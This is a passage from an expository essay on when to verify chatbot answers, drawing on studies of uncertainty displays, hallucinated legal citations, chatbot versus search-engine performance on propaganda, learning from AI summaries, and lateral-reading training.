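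### Marking the doubtful parts

A single confidence figure does not identify which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays with 192 participants, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini. The model's answers were right on four questions and wrong on the other four. The researchers generated the responses in advance so that everyone read the same text. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and each of the other groups saw a different display:

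- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole response;
- a diagram that broke the response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each;
- the response itself with uncertain words shaded red.

The first two displays used scores that the model wrote when asked how uncertain it was. The shading came from the probabilities of the tokens. For a word made of $k$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, the uncertainty was

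$$u = 1 - \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i\right).$$

A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have an uncertainty of 29%. A word can get a high uncertainty score just because several synonyms would fit, while a false date that the model generates every time can get a low one.

Participants could open links supplied with the answer or use a search tool, so this experiment measured verification as well as trust. Those who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no display of uncertainty. The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so difficult.

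The most worrying result is the reduction in checking. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that the diagram led people to rely on the model's own account of its uncertainty instead of looking elsewhere. The same model wrote the answer, the supporting and opposing arguments in the diagram, and the scores, so examining the diagram is not an independent check, though it may feel like one. The researchers kept cases where the model was confident and wrong, because current systems behave that way. The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the experiment cannot show that the level of detail alone caused the results.

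### Warnings and checking tools

Major chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, yet Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers without examining them. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, some participants saw a comparable warning, a small icon indicating that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply, or could choose to click it, and the rest had neither feature. The icon alone did not lower trust in the chatbot, which fell only among people who used the button.

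When the button was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked it. The share is probably lower in everyday use, because these participants thought they were testing a product and could check with a single click, whereas following a citation means leaving the conversation and reading a page. Those who chose to click may also have been more doubtful already, so the check may not have caused all of their lower trust.

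Warnings may work better when they name a specific weakness. Scientific American reports a study in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check the output on that task, but the warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems. Developers therefore cannot assume that a notice will work for one kind of question because it works for another.

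### When a false claim enters a decision

An unchecked claim can affect a decision even when the person has other information. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two studies, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people chose a medication after reviewing standard information and then receiving an AI reply with false claims of varying severity. In the first study, more severe hallucinations changed how participants understood a relationship between risks. They also changed how much weight participants gave to how soon a medicine starts working compared with how long it lasts.

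The false claims affected the participants' reasoning even though they had already read other material. People who follow the advice to consult another source can evidently read one without comparing the answer with it point by point.

### Invented cases in court filings

Participants in experiments lose nothing by believing a wrong answer about a stranger's illness, but lawyers who file a false citation can lose money and reputation. Lawyers can also look up a case in a legal database, though some still do not. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Scientific American, more than one judge has since remarked that attorneys should know by now to check AI-generated material before filing it, yet hallucinations keep appearing.

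An invented case in a court filing is strong evidence that the lawyer relied on the AI's answer alone, because a search for the case would normally have exposed it. The filing shows what a professional actually did, so in one respect it is more informative than a survey in which lawyers describe their own habits. In *United States v. Farris*, the authorities were real but quotations were false, so looking up each case by name would not have exposed the errors.

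A count of such filings does not show how often lawyers fail to check. Let $F$ be the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, $s$ the share that reach the court with an invented case, and $d$ the share of those that someone notices and records. The count is then

$$\text{recorded cases} = F \times s \times d,$$

and only the product is visible. With invented numbers, 100 recorded cases could come from 10,000 filings of which 2% contained an invented case, or from 100,000 filings of which 0.2% did, if half were caught each time. A rising count could mean that lawyers have become more careless, but it could also mean that more of them use AI or that judges and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting invented cases.

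Courts are unusual because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation. No opponent checks the answer when a patient reads about a medicine or a student copies a reference into an essay, so most unchecked errors outside the courts probably leave no public record.

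## The argument against relying on a generated answer alone

Repeating a chatbot's answer without consulting anything else is often perfectly reasonable. The case against it rests on four premises, which hold for some questions and fail for others:

1. Some generated answers are wrong.
2. The text of an answer does not reliably show whether that answer is wrong.
3. Some wrong answers are costly, either to the person who acts on them or to someone else.
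4. An independent check would catch enough of the errors at an acceptable price.

When all four hold, the person should check the answer before acting on it. The evidence for the first two is strong. About one in eight of Claude Fable 5.2's answers to specialist questions were wrong, and readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The third and fourth depend on what is at stake and whether a better source is available.

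### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, $c$ the cost of checking, and $d$ the probability that the check catches an error in time to prevent the loss. Someone who does not check has an expected loss of $pL$. Someone who does check pays $c$ and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for a total of $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

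$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

The second premise affects which value of $p$ to use. Because wrong answers mostly look like right ones, a reader has to use the error rate for the kind of question being asked. If wrong answers looked different, the reader could assign each answer its own probability of being wrong and check only the suspicious ones.

Suppose one person asks when a film came out, to settle an argument with a friend, and another asks how much of a medicine to give a child. The numbers below are illustrative.

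| | Film's release year | Child's medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the answer is wrong, $p$ | 2% | 2% |
| Chance a check catches the error, $d$ | 90% | 90% |
| Average loss from a wrong answer, $L$ | $1 | $50,000 |
| Cost of checking, $c$ | $0.50 | $5 |
| Expected loss prevented, $p \times d \times L$ | $0.018 | $900 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The two answers are equally likely to be wrong, so the verdicts differ almost entirely because of the stakes. Checking the film's date would be worthwhile only if the model was wrong more than about 56% of the time, while checking the dose would be worthwhile if it was wrong more than once in 9,000 answers. Nobody can put an exact value on harm to a child, but the result would be the same if the loss were a hundredth as large.

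The loss includes harm to other people. If a journalist prints a false claim, it may harm every reader, while checking it takes the same effort however many people read it. The value of $d$ depends on the check being independent. It would be zero for someone who checked Google's glue advice against the Reddit post it came from.

### The time it takes

Checking a chatbot's answers uses up some of the time the chatbot saves. Suppose someone has 100 questions that would each take ten minutes to research without AI, or 1,000 minutes in total. A chatbot answers each in one minute. If a check takes five minutes, checking every answer brings the total to 600 minutes, and checking only the 20 with the highest stakes brings it to 200. But if a check takes as long as the original research, checking every answer brings the total to 1,100 minutes, which is longer than researching the questions without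 the chatbot.

The objection therefore succeeds against a policy of checking everything whenever checking takes as much effort as finding the answer from scratch. It is much weaker against the rule, which recommends a check only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Checking is also often quicker than research, because the answer provides something to look for, such as the name of a court case. A long generated report is harder to check, since it may contain a hundred claims, but the rule applies to each claim separately, and most of them may not affect the decision.

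### When the checker is worse than the model

A check can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let $f$ be the probability that this happens when the original answer was right, and suppose the new error does as much harm as the old one would have. The condition becomes

$$p \times d \times L > c + (1-p) \times f \times L.$$

In the medicine example, checking does more harm than good if it makes more than about 1.8% of the correct doses wrong. If the model were wrong only 0.2% of the time, that limit would fall to about 0.17%. As models improve, checkers therefore need to be more careful, because a careless check will eventually do more harm than good.

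When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments overrode a model, they were right less often than it was. Expertise does not always help. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses a test in which language models clearly outperformed 171 neuroscience experts at picking the real version of a neuroscience abstract over one with an altered result. According to the paper, a large gap in performance may prevent people and models from improving on each other's judgments.

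But in both cases, people were judging from their own knowledge and the text in front of them. A parent who reads the leaflet in the medicine box has evidence that came from neither the parent nor the chatbot. If the leaflet and the chatbot disagree, the parent can ask a pharmacist before choosing between them. The objection is a good reason not to overrule a model on a hunch, and it limits the fourth premise to people who can find and understand a suitable source.

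### Other sources also make mistakes

Doctors misremember doses, encyclopedias contain errors, and search engines can rank false pages highly. The rule applies to all of them because it doesn't depend on who or what produced the answer. Someone who checks every chatbot answer but believes the first search result may be trusting the less reliable one.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares six chatbots with web access to four search engines. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and put all 30 to the chatbots and search engines in July 2026. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question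 was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots corrected the premise.

The chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 responses, or 6.7%. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%, because every relevant link repeated the falsehood. These counts come from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. The totals match NPR's description of the test.

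The comparison depends partly on the scoring. NPR counted a response as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbot responses met all three conditions. Roughly 45 did not, so about 33 of those must have been muddled rather than complete failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped earlier would have been misled. If the muddled responses counted as failures, the chatbots' failure rate would be about 25%, higher than the search engines'.

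The scoring was lenient to the search engines too. A page passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, though a reader would still have to find that link and believe it. Neither figure measures how many people would have ended up believing something false. The sample of 15 stories is also small, and a quarter of the search pages came from Yandex, a Russian search engine. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context.

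The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and they left the false stories unchallenged more often than ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they covered. A result for chatbots therefore does not apply to every product that generates answers.

The chatbots also depended on corrections that people had published. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. The language of the question may matter as well. When NPR's researchers asked in English how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard asked the Chinese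 chatbot DeepSeek a similar question in Mandarin, and DeepSeek cited a Russian state outlet to support the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

The test is good evidence that a chatbot can be a better first source than a page of links. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with chatbots outside his own expertise. The test also supports consulting a second source, which is what the argument against sole reliance recommends. If the failures were independent, a chatbot and a page of search results would both fail on only about 1% of the questions. The real figure is probably higher because chatbots search the same web, but if the chatbot fails on 6.7% of the questions, both cannot fail on more than that.

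### A model that declines when it should

The first two premises would both be weaker if a model reliably said "I don't know" when it lacked an answer. Fewer of its answers would be wrong, and that reply would give readers the visible warning that is missing according to the second premise. Some models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, have become much better at this.

Many questions may be safe to trust to such a model without checking, and the film example is safe even with an ordinary model. Showing that a model is reliable enough for the dose question is much harder, because checking is worthwhile unless errors are rarer than one in 9,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need the model to answer about 27,000 suitable dose questions in a row without a mistake. The specialist test on which Argon did so well has 3,000 questions, covering many subjects.

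Test results also apply only while the model keeps behaving as it did in the test, and its behavior can change within a year. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that in NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts about false news claims and repeated the falsehood in 18%. A year later, they declined none and repeated the falsehood in 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had given the chatbots web access and updated them to answer more prompts.

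If both rates are shares of all prompts, false answers rose from 26% to 35% of the answers given. The chatbots had become less accurate when they answered, but part of the apparent doubling came from questions they would previously have declined. Those models are now old, so the figures are not a guide to current accuracy. However, an update can still change when a chatbot declines to answer, so what a user has learned about one version may not apply to the next.

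### What makes it reasonable to believe a speaker

Hardly anyone checks most of what they know. People learn their own date of birth from their parents and the distance to the sun from a book. Philosophers call such sources testimony, and if people had to verify all of it, they would have very few beliefs.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig defended trust in experts. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He argued that a person can have good reason to believe a claim because they have good reason to think someone else does. On this view, deferring to an expert can be more rational than trying to work out the answer oneself.

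Hardwig's argument creates a difficulty for the fourth premise. The parent who looks up a dose in a leaflet has not tested the medicine and has only moved from trusting a chatbot to trusting a manufacturer. But the parent knows that the manufacturer can test the medicine, that regulators review the leaflet, and that the manufacturer may have to pay if the leaflet is wrong. A check is useful when it replaces a source of unknown reliability with one the reader has specific reasons to trust.

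Philosophers disagree about how much evidence a listener needs before believing what someone says. Followers of David Hume hold that testimony deserves belief to the extent that experience has shown such testimony to be reliable, while followers of Thomas Reid hold that listeners may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it. Hume's view can justify trusting a chatbot on subjects where it has a good record. Reid's view is harder to apply to software because he based the right to believe on a natural human tendency to tell the truth. Even if it did apply, the known rate of hallucination would be a reason to doubt a chatbot's answers on obscure subjects.

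In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call statements by machines "quasi-testimony". They accept that a machine can inform people much as a speaker does, but point out that it lacks a human speaker's moral standing and makes different kinds of errors. Shao, in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, adds that hallucinations often have no identifiable author or agenda, which may make people less likely to challenge them. A company can still be responsible for what its software tells people. Shao cites Air Canada, which faced legal consequences after its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares.

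People trust a thermometer without expecting sincerity from it, because tests have shown that it works. They could trust a language model on the same basis. *The calculator analogy*, a philosophical paper about the intellectual virtues people need when using language models, compares the models with calculators. A calculator is reliable on practically every sum that fits its display, and it shows an error message when asked to divide by zero. A language model accepts questions on any subject, but its reliability varies widely across those questions, and it shows no error message when it is unreliable.

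A record of accuracy justifies trust only for the kinds of question it covers. Shao mentions one result in which only 0.6% of the references ChatGPT gave on scientific topics with broad consensus were hallucinated. That would be a good reason to believe that a cited paper on such a topic exists, but not to trust a reference in a field with few publications.

### What a single answer leaves out

Even if a chatbot never stated a falsehood, one argument against relying on it alone would remain, because a true answer can still omit what the reader needs. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender made this argument before ChatGPT existed, in reply to *Rethinking Search*, in which Google researchers Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) suggested that a language model should answer people's questions as a domain expert would, instead of referring them to documents. The Google researchers acknowledged that the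 models of the time hallucinated and could not cite the documents behind their statements.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, object to the goal as well as the technology. They distinguish between looking something up, learning about it and investigating it. A single answer works well for looking up the height of Mount Fuji, but someone preparing to climb it for the first time may not know which questions to ask.

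One of their examples is a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" Government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies all have web pages that match this question. A list of links would show the tenant that these groups exist and differ. A paragraph composed from several of the pages might be accurate in every sentence and still keep the tenant from seeing the full range of options.

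A second example is someone who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's insurance plan or hospital, which a reader could at least guess from the web addresses in a list of search results. According to the University of Washington, a friend of Bender's waited a long time on hold for a nurse who could not help because the friend belonged to the wrong medical plan. The phone line existed, so confirming the number would not have revealed the problem.

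Shah and Bender also argue that a direct answer seems final, and that answering a loaded question endorses the assumption behind it. In 2021, Google answered a question about the ugliest language in India by naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. A better system would have rejected the idea that there is an ugliest language. They warn that a composite answer in a single voice gives the reader little information for judging its origins or biases.

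Parts of the paper are out of date. Shah and Bender denied that language models could reason at all, but current models solve problems that require reasoning. Systems that search for sources now attach links, and in the NPR test every chatbot rejected the false premise about the monastery. A tenant can also ask a chatbot to list different kinds of help and who runs each. But the tenant has to think of asking, and Shah and Bender argued that people often do not know what they are missing.

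Research on newer systems supports the concern about range. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), the ratio of certain to tentative language was 0.39 in answers from a GPT model without search and 0.49 in answers from two search-grounded systems, one of which was Google's AI Overviews. The answers gave more coverage to sources written with certainty and less to highly subjective ones. The citations could therefore suggest a wider range of views than the text contained.

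*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that Reddit Answers, a tool that summarises discussions on the forum site Reddit, favoured comments that were already prominent. The tool was also more likely to keep formal language and instructions than personal experience and expressions of support. Someone who asks how others have coped with an illness may well want the personal accounts most. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

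Adding links only partly solves the problem. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) argues that retrieval restores some of the connection between a claim and its origin, but that readers still see the finished answer before the source, if they see the source at all. This matters most when readers need to know who made the claim. For example, they would judge a claim that a mattress suits side sleepers differently if it came from a manufacturer rather than a testing laboratory.

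In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that people visited a broader set of websites after they began using language models, and increasingly combined the models with ordinary search. Their attention also spread from a few dominant sites to many others. This is evidence against the idea that generated answers necessarily narrow what people read, although the finding is an association, and other changes in the users' lives could account for some of it. However, a single answer can omit alternatives even if its readers visit more sites overall, and users who combine a model with search are not relying on the model alone.

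### What people learn from a summary

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, testing whether people learn less from a generated summary than from web links, even when the summary contains the same facts. In most of them, people researched a practical topic using one or the other and then wrote advice for a friend.

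Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes the first four:

| Experiment | Comparison | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,104 people) | ChatGPT or Google search, on planting a vegetable garden | The overall difference |
| 2 (1,979 people) | The same results presented as a summary or as linked websites, after one query | Whether the difference remains when the facts are the same |
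| 3 | Google's AI Overview or ordinary Google results, on living more healthily | Whether the difference remains on one platform |
| 4 | Ratings of the advice written in experiment 3 | Whether readers notice the difference |

People who used the summaries spent less time learning than people who used links, and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter, contained fewer facts and varied less from person to person. Melumad (2025) adds in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that readers who did not know which tool the writers had used found this advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

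The second experiment is the most informative because both groups received the same facts, so errors or omissions in the summary cannot explain the difference. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to effort, since people who read separate pages have to combine the information themselves. Allowing only one query made the comparison fairer but less like ordinary use.

Links to sources evidently do little for people who already feel they have their answer. In another experiment, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one in four clicked any of the links, and that the group's knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used ordinary search.

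The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer of Carnegie Mellon University told Science News Explores that chatbot users could get some of the benefit of searching by following the links or checking the facts. In his view, the experiments show that people don't naturally use chatbots as well as they might, not that people should give them up. Melumad largely agrees, and she recommends chatbots for quick factual questions.

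The method has limits too. As Hedrih points out, participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so people with a real interest in the subject might behave differently. The researchers also inferred depth of knowledge largely from what participants reported and wrote. Short advice may reflect low effort as much as shallow knowledge, and someone who learned enough from a summary in two minutes might reasonably prefer to save the time.

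Studies of language models in education are more favourable overall. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which tended to find moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge. The meta-analyses cover many ways of using the tools, whereas Melumad and Yun compared a summary with a set of links. A student who argues with a chatbot or answers its questions does more of the thinking than one who reads its summary.

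*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes two experiments that illustrate why a feeling of learning is a poor guide to actual learning. In one, people who researched online with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but the search users seemed to engage with the material more deeply. In the other, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but scored lower on a test than students who studied in traditional ways.

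Relying on chatbots might also make people worse at checking them. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* reports on a four-week study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that quizzed 67 people on whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. The findings suggest that relying too much on chatbots could weaken people's own ability to recognise misinformation, though the evidence is tentative with so few participants. If the effect is real, each unchecked answer lowers the chance of catching a later error, a small harm that the expected-loss rule leaves out.

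### Which premises hold for which questions

The argument from error and the argument from omission apply to different questions. The table lists typical cases, but a particular model or user may be an exception.

| Kind of question | Are errors likely? | Does the text reveal them? | Are they costly? | Is a good check affordable? | Is the answer enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact with little at stake, such as a film's release year | Rarely | No | No | Yes, but not worth it | Yes |
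| Something the user can test at once, such as a forgotten word or a spreadsheet formula | Sometimes | Often, on use | Rarely | The test is the check | Usually, once tested |
| An obscure fact or quotation for publication | Often | No | Often | Usually | No |
| A medicine dose or a legal deadline | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An open choice, such as where a tenant can get help | Omissions are likely | No | Often | Yes, by comparing several sources | No |
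| A subject the user wants to understand | Varies | No | Varies | Yes, by reading sources | No, even if it is all true |
| An urgent question with no other source within reach | Varies | No | Often | No | It depends on the cost of doing nothing |

Questions with the same form can belong in different rows of the table. Shah and Bender discuss a person who takes OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asks a chatbot how many drinks they can have that evening. The question calls for a single number, as a trivia question might, but a wrong answer could kill the person.

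In the last row, the fourth premise fails and the rule cannot recommend a check. The person has to compare acting on the answer with not acting at all. If acting on a right answer brings a gain $G$, acting is worthwhile only when

$$(1-p) \times G > p \times L.$$

A hiker without a guidebook or a phone signal might ask a model stored on a phone whether a wild mushroom is edible. Even if the model is right 99% of the time, the hiker should not eat the mushroom, because a wrong answer could be fatal and a snack is not worth that risk. If someone lost in the cold asks the same model how to build a shelter, the unchecked answer is worth following, because doing nothing may be more dangerous.

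## How to use a generated answer as a starting point

A generated answer contains names, dates and figures that a person can look up. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study he had co-written about poetry workshops. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study did not look at memory, and the figure does not appear in it. Illingworth noticed the error because the paper was his, but anyone else would have had to open it. He estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten.

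### The procedure

1. Split the answer into separate claims, each of which could be true or false by itself. A library guide from Kalamazoo College recommends this and uses the example of a ChatGPT essay about Jim Henson's undergraduate years at Ohio State University, where he supposedly joined the puppetry club. Henson, who created the Muppets, studied at the University of Maryland. The mistake was already in the request, so the list should include whatever the question assumed.
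2. Pick the claims that matter to the decision and are likely to fail. Names, figures, dates, quotations and facts that few documents repeat are the usual candidates. Strong verbs such as "proves" and "causes" also deserve a look, because Illingworth now finds invented references rare and exaggeration common, as when a summary turns a correlation into a cause.
3. Open the cited page and find the passage. The browser's search function will locate a figure or an unusual name, though it may take one search for "30" and another for "thirty". Read the surrounding paragraph and note the page's date. If the answer cites nothing, ask for the title, author, year, link and exact supporting sentence. Illingworth warns that a model can invent these too, so the reply only provides something to open.
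4. Look for a second source that does not depend on the first. William & Mary's *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), a classroom exercise, has students compare a Google summary with two of its cited pages and then choose a search result that the summary did not cite. Even that page may not be independent, since many news sites print the same agency report. Identical wording is a warning sign. The best second source is often whoever keeps the original record, such as a court or a statistics office.

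### When no source turns up

How much an unsuccessful search counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to find support if the claim were true. Suppose 90% of claims of a certain kind are true, and a search never finds support for a false one. If the search finds support for 95% of the true claims, a claim for which it finds none has a 31% chance of being true. If it finds support for only half of the true claims, that chance is 82%.

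Published court decisions and journal articles are usually easy to find if they exist, because catalogues and databases list them. If a thorough search of the right database finds nothing, it is sensible to drop the claim. But a detail of village history may be true and still appear nowhere online. A writer can leave it out, ask a librarian or local specialist, or describe it as unconfirmed. Someone who cannot confirm a medicine dose should ask a pharmacist before giving it.

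An AI assistant can mistake the absence of a report for a denial. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the European broadcasters' audit, describes Perplexity's answer to a question about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

### One answer checked from start to finish

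Suppose a student writing an article about Türkiye's relations with NATO and the European Union gets the five claims below from a chatbot. The answer is invented, but the NATO membership count and the Wikipedia article come from real answers in the broadcasters' toolkit.

| Claim and its citation | What the cited page shows | What a second source shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye joined NATO in 1952. (a NATO page) | It gives the year | An encyclopedia gives the same year | Keep it |
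| NATO has 30 members, and Sweden has not yet joined. (a 2023 CBC story) | It supports the claim | NATO's current list has 32 members, including Sweden | Correct it |
| Türkiye applied to join what is now the EU in 1987. (a news story about the start of membership talks in 2005) | It does not mention 1987 | The European Commission's page on Türkiye gives 1987 | Keep the claim and replace the citation |
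| The EU ended the membership talks in 2018. (conclusions of the EU Council) | It describes the talks as at a standstill | News reports from 2018 also describe a standstill | Reword it |
| The EU's policy for admitting new members is called "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". (a Wikipedia article) | The article does not exist | No EU page mentions such a policy | Delete it |

A student can catch some outdated claims by opening the cited page. When ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, the page it cited reported that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. But the cited page can also be outdated. In the audit, Microsoft's Copilot gave an old count of NATO members, accurately citing a 2023 CBC story even though Sweden had joined in 2024. To catch this error, the student has to notice the story's date or consult a current list.

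Searching the 2005 news story for "1987" shows within seconds that the citation does not support the date, although the date is correct. In the audit, ChatGPT listed Shropshire among the places with orders to keep poultry indoors because of bird flu. The cited BBC article did not contain this claim, and Shropshire had no such order at the time. Both claims were missing from their cited sources, so only a second source could show which one was true.

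The claim about the end of the talks is close to its source but too strong, so noticing the error takes careful reading. A student who only searched the document for "Turkey" and "negotiations" would find both words and might stop checking.

The dead link exposes the invented Wikipedia article. Web addresses can also change, so the student should search for the article's title and then for the policy itself. Invented references to books and articles are harder to spot because they often contain real parts. *Evaluate GenAI output*, a guide from California State University, Northridge, shows a ChatGPT list of sources on *The Great Gatsby* in which every author and book was real but none of the articles existed, so looking up the authors alone would not have caught the fakes. Real references may also be irrelevant. According to the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*,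 chemistry students checked AI-supplied references, and only 58% of those they verified as authentic were relevant to the essay topic.

If the student only wanted to know whether Türkiye belongs to the EU, none of these five claims would need checking.

### Lateral reading

Finding a passage confirms what a page contains, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the page. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University evaluate live websites. The historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on a site and judging it by features such as its logo and domain name. The fact-checkers read laterally, taking a quick look and then opening new browser tabs to search for what other people had written about the site.

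In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy has 64,000 members, while the College is a group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before looking up the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew scored participants' conclusions about the College from 0 to 2. The fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16, and most students judged the College more reliable than the Academy. The groups were small, and looking up the organisation was bound to help because the names were so similar, but the differences in scores are very large.

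Vertical reading works even less well on a generated answer. According to the writing scholar Laflen, vertical readers examine features such as an author's name and the presence of citations. A chatbot's answer has no author, and its citations may be invented. A lateral reader checks the claim elsewhere and looks up the publisher of each page the answer cites.

People can learn the method, although the gains vary. Andrews (2022), *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, describes a randomised trial of about 500 American high school students, half of whom had six 50-minute lessons. Those students doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points. The Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking 101* reports that the scores of 3,488 students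 at Georgia State University rose by 18% with a shorter, 150-minute course. That figure compares the start of a semester with its end, so other teaching may account for part of the gain.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, and for lateral reading it was 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.55 would put the average trained person ahead of about 71% of untrained people. But results differed so much that a new study of any of these methods could plausibly find anything from a small loss to a large gain. Training changed how people searched (0.51) more than it improved their judgements of credibility (0.29).

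The gains from lessons in checking online information may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a trial with 2,666 German adults. Lessons on lateral reading and on searching for specific claims both produced small improvements. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the one that received neither lesson, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically clear.

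In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues taught high school students a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucination in June 2025 and compared how 19 of them worked before and after it. Before the lesson, students answering questions about current events checked only 26% of the provided chatbot's answers with another source, although 71% were wrong. After the lesson, all but one student got every question right, and most no longer began with that chatbot. The lesson made little difference to how they worked in a second exercise, which asked them to find ten links to support one side of a debate.

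The improvement may have come partly from experience as well as teaching, because the students had learned which of their earlier answers were wrong. One student reported switching to Google because the chatbot "lied to me" last time. The chatbot's wording also seemed to matter. Students checked three of the 16 answers that it stated outright and three of the four in which it recommended verification, though these numbers are very small.

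General warnings can also make people too suspicious. The University of Warwick's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* summarises a study in which a short lesson did not significantly reduce students' reliance on wrong advice but led them to reject more right advice. Telling people to search is not enough either. *Althea* (2026), which describes an AI fact-checking system, cites evidence that asking people to evaluate a claim by searching online can increase their belief in false claims. People often cannot tell which evidence matters. Lateral reading helps with part of this problem, because the searcher learns who published each result before relying on it.

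### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Software can look for signs of guessing by asking a model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. The program collects several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. If $\hat p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and there are $K$ groups, the semantic entropy is

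$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k.$$

A low value means that the answers agree and a high one that they are scattered. Suppose a program asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1931 ten times | 0 |
| 1931 nine times, 1934 once | 0.33 |
| 1931 five times, 1934 three times, 1928 twice | 1.03 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would score 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect this kind of error, which they call confabulation, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

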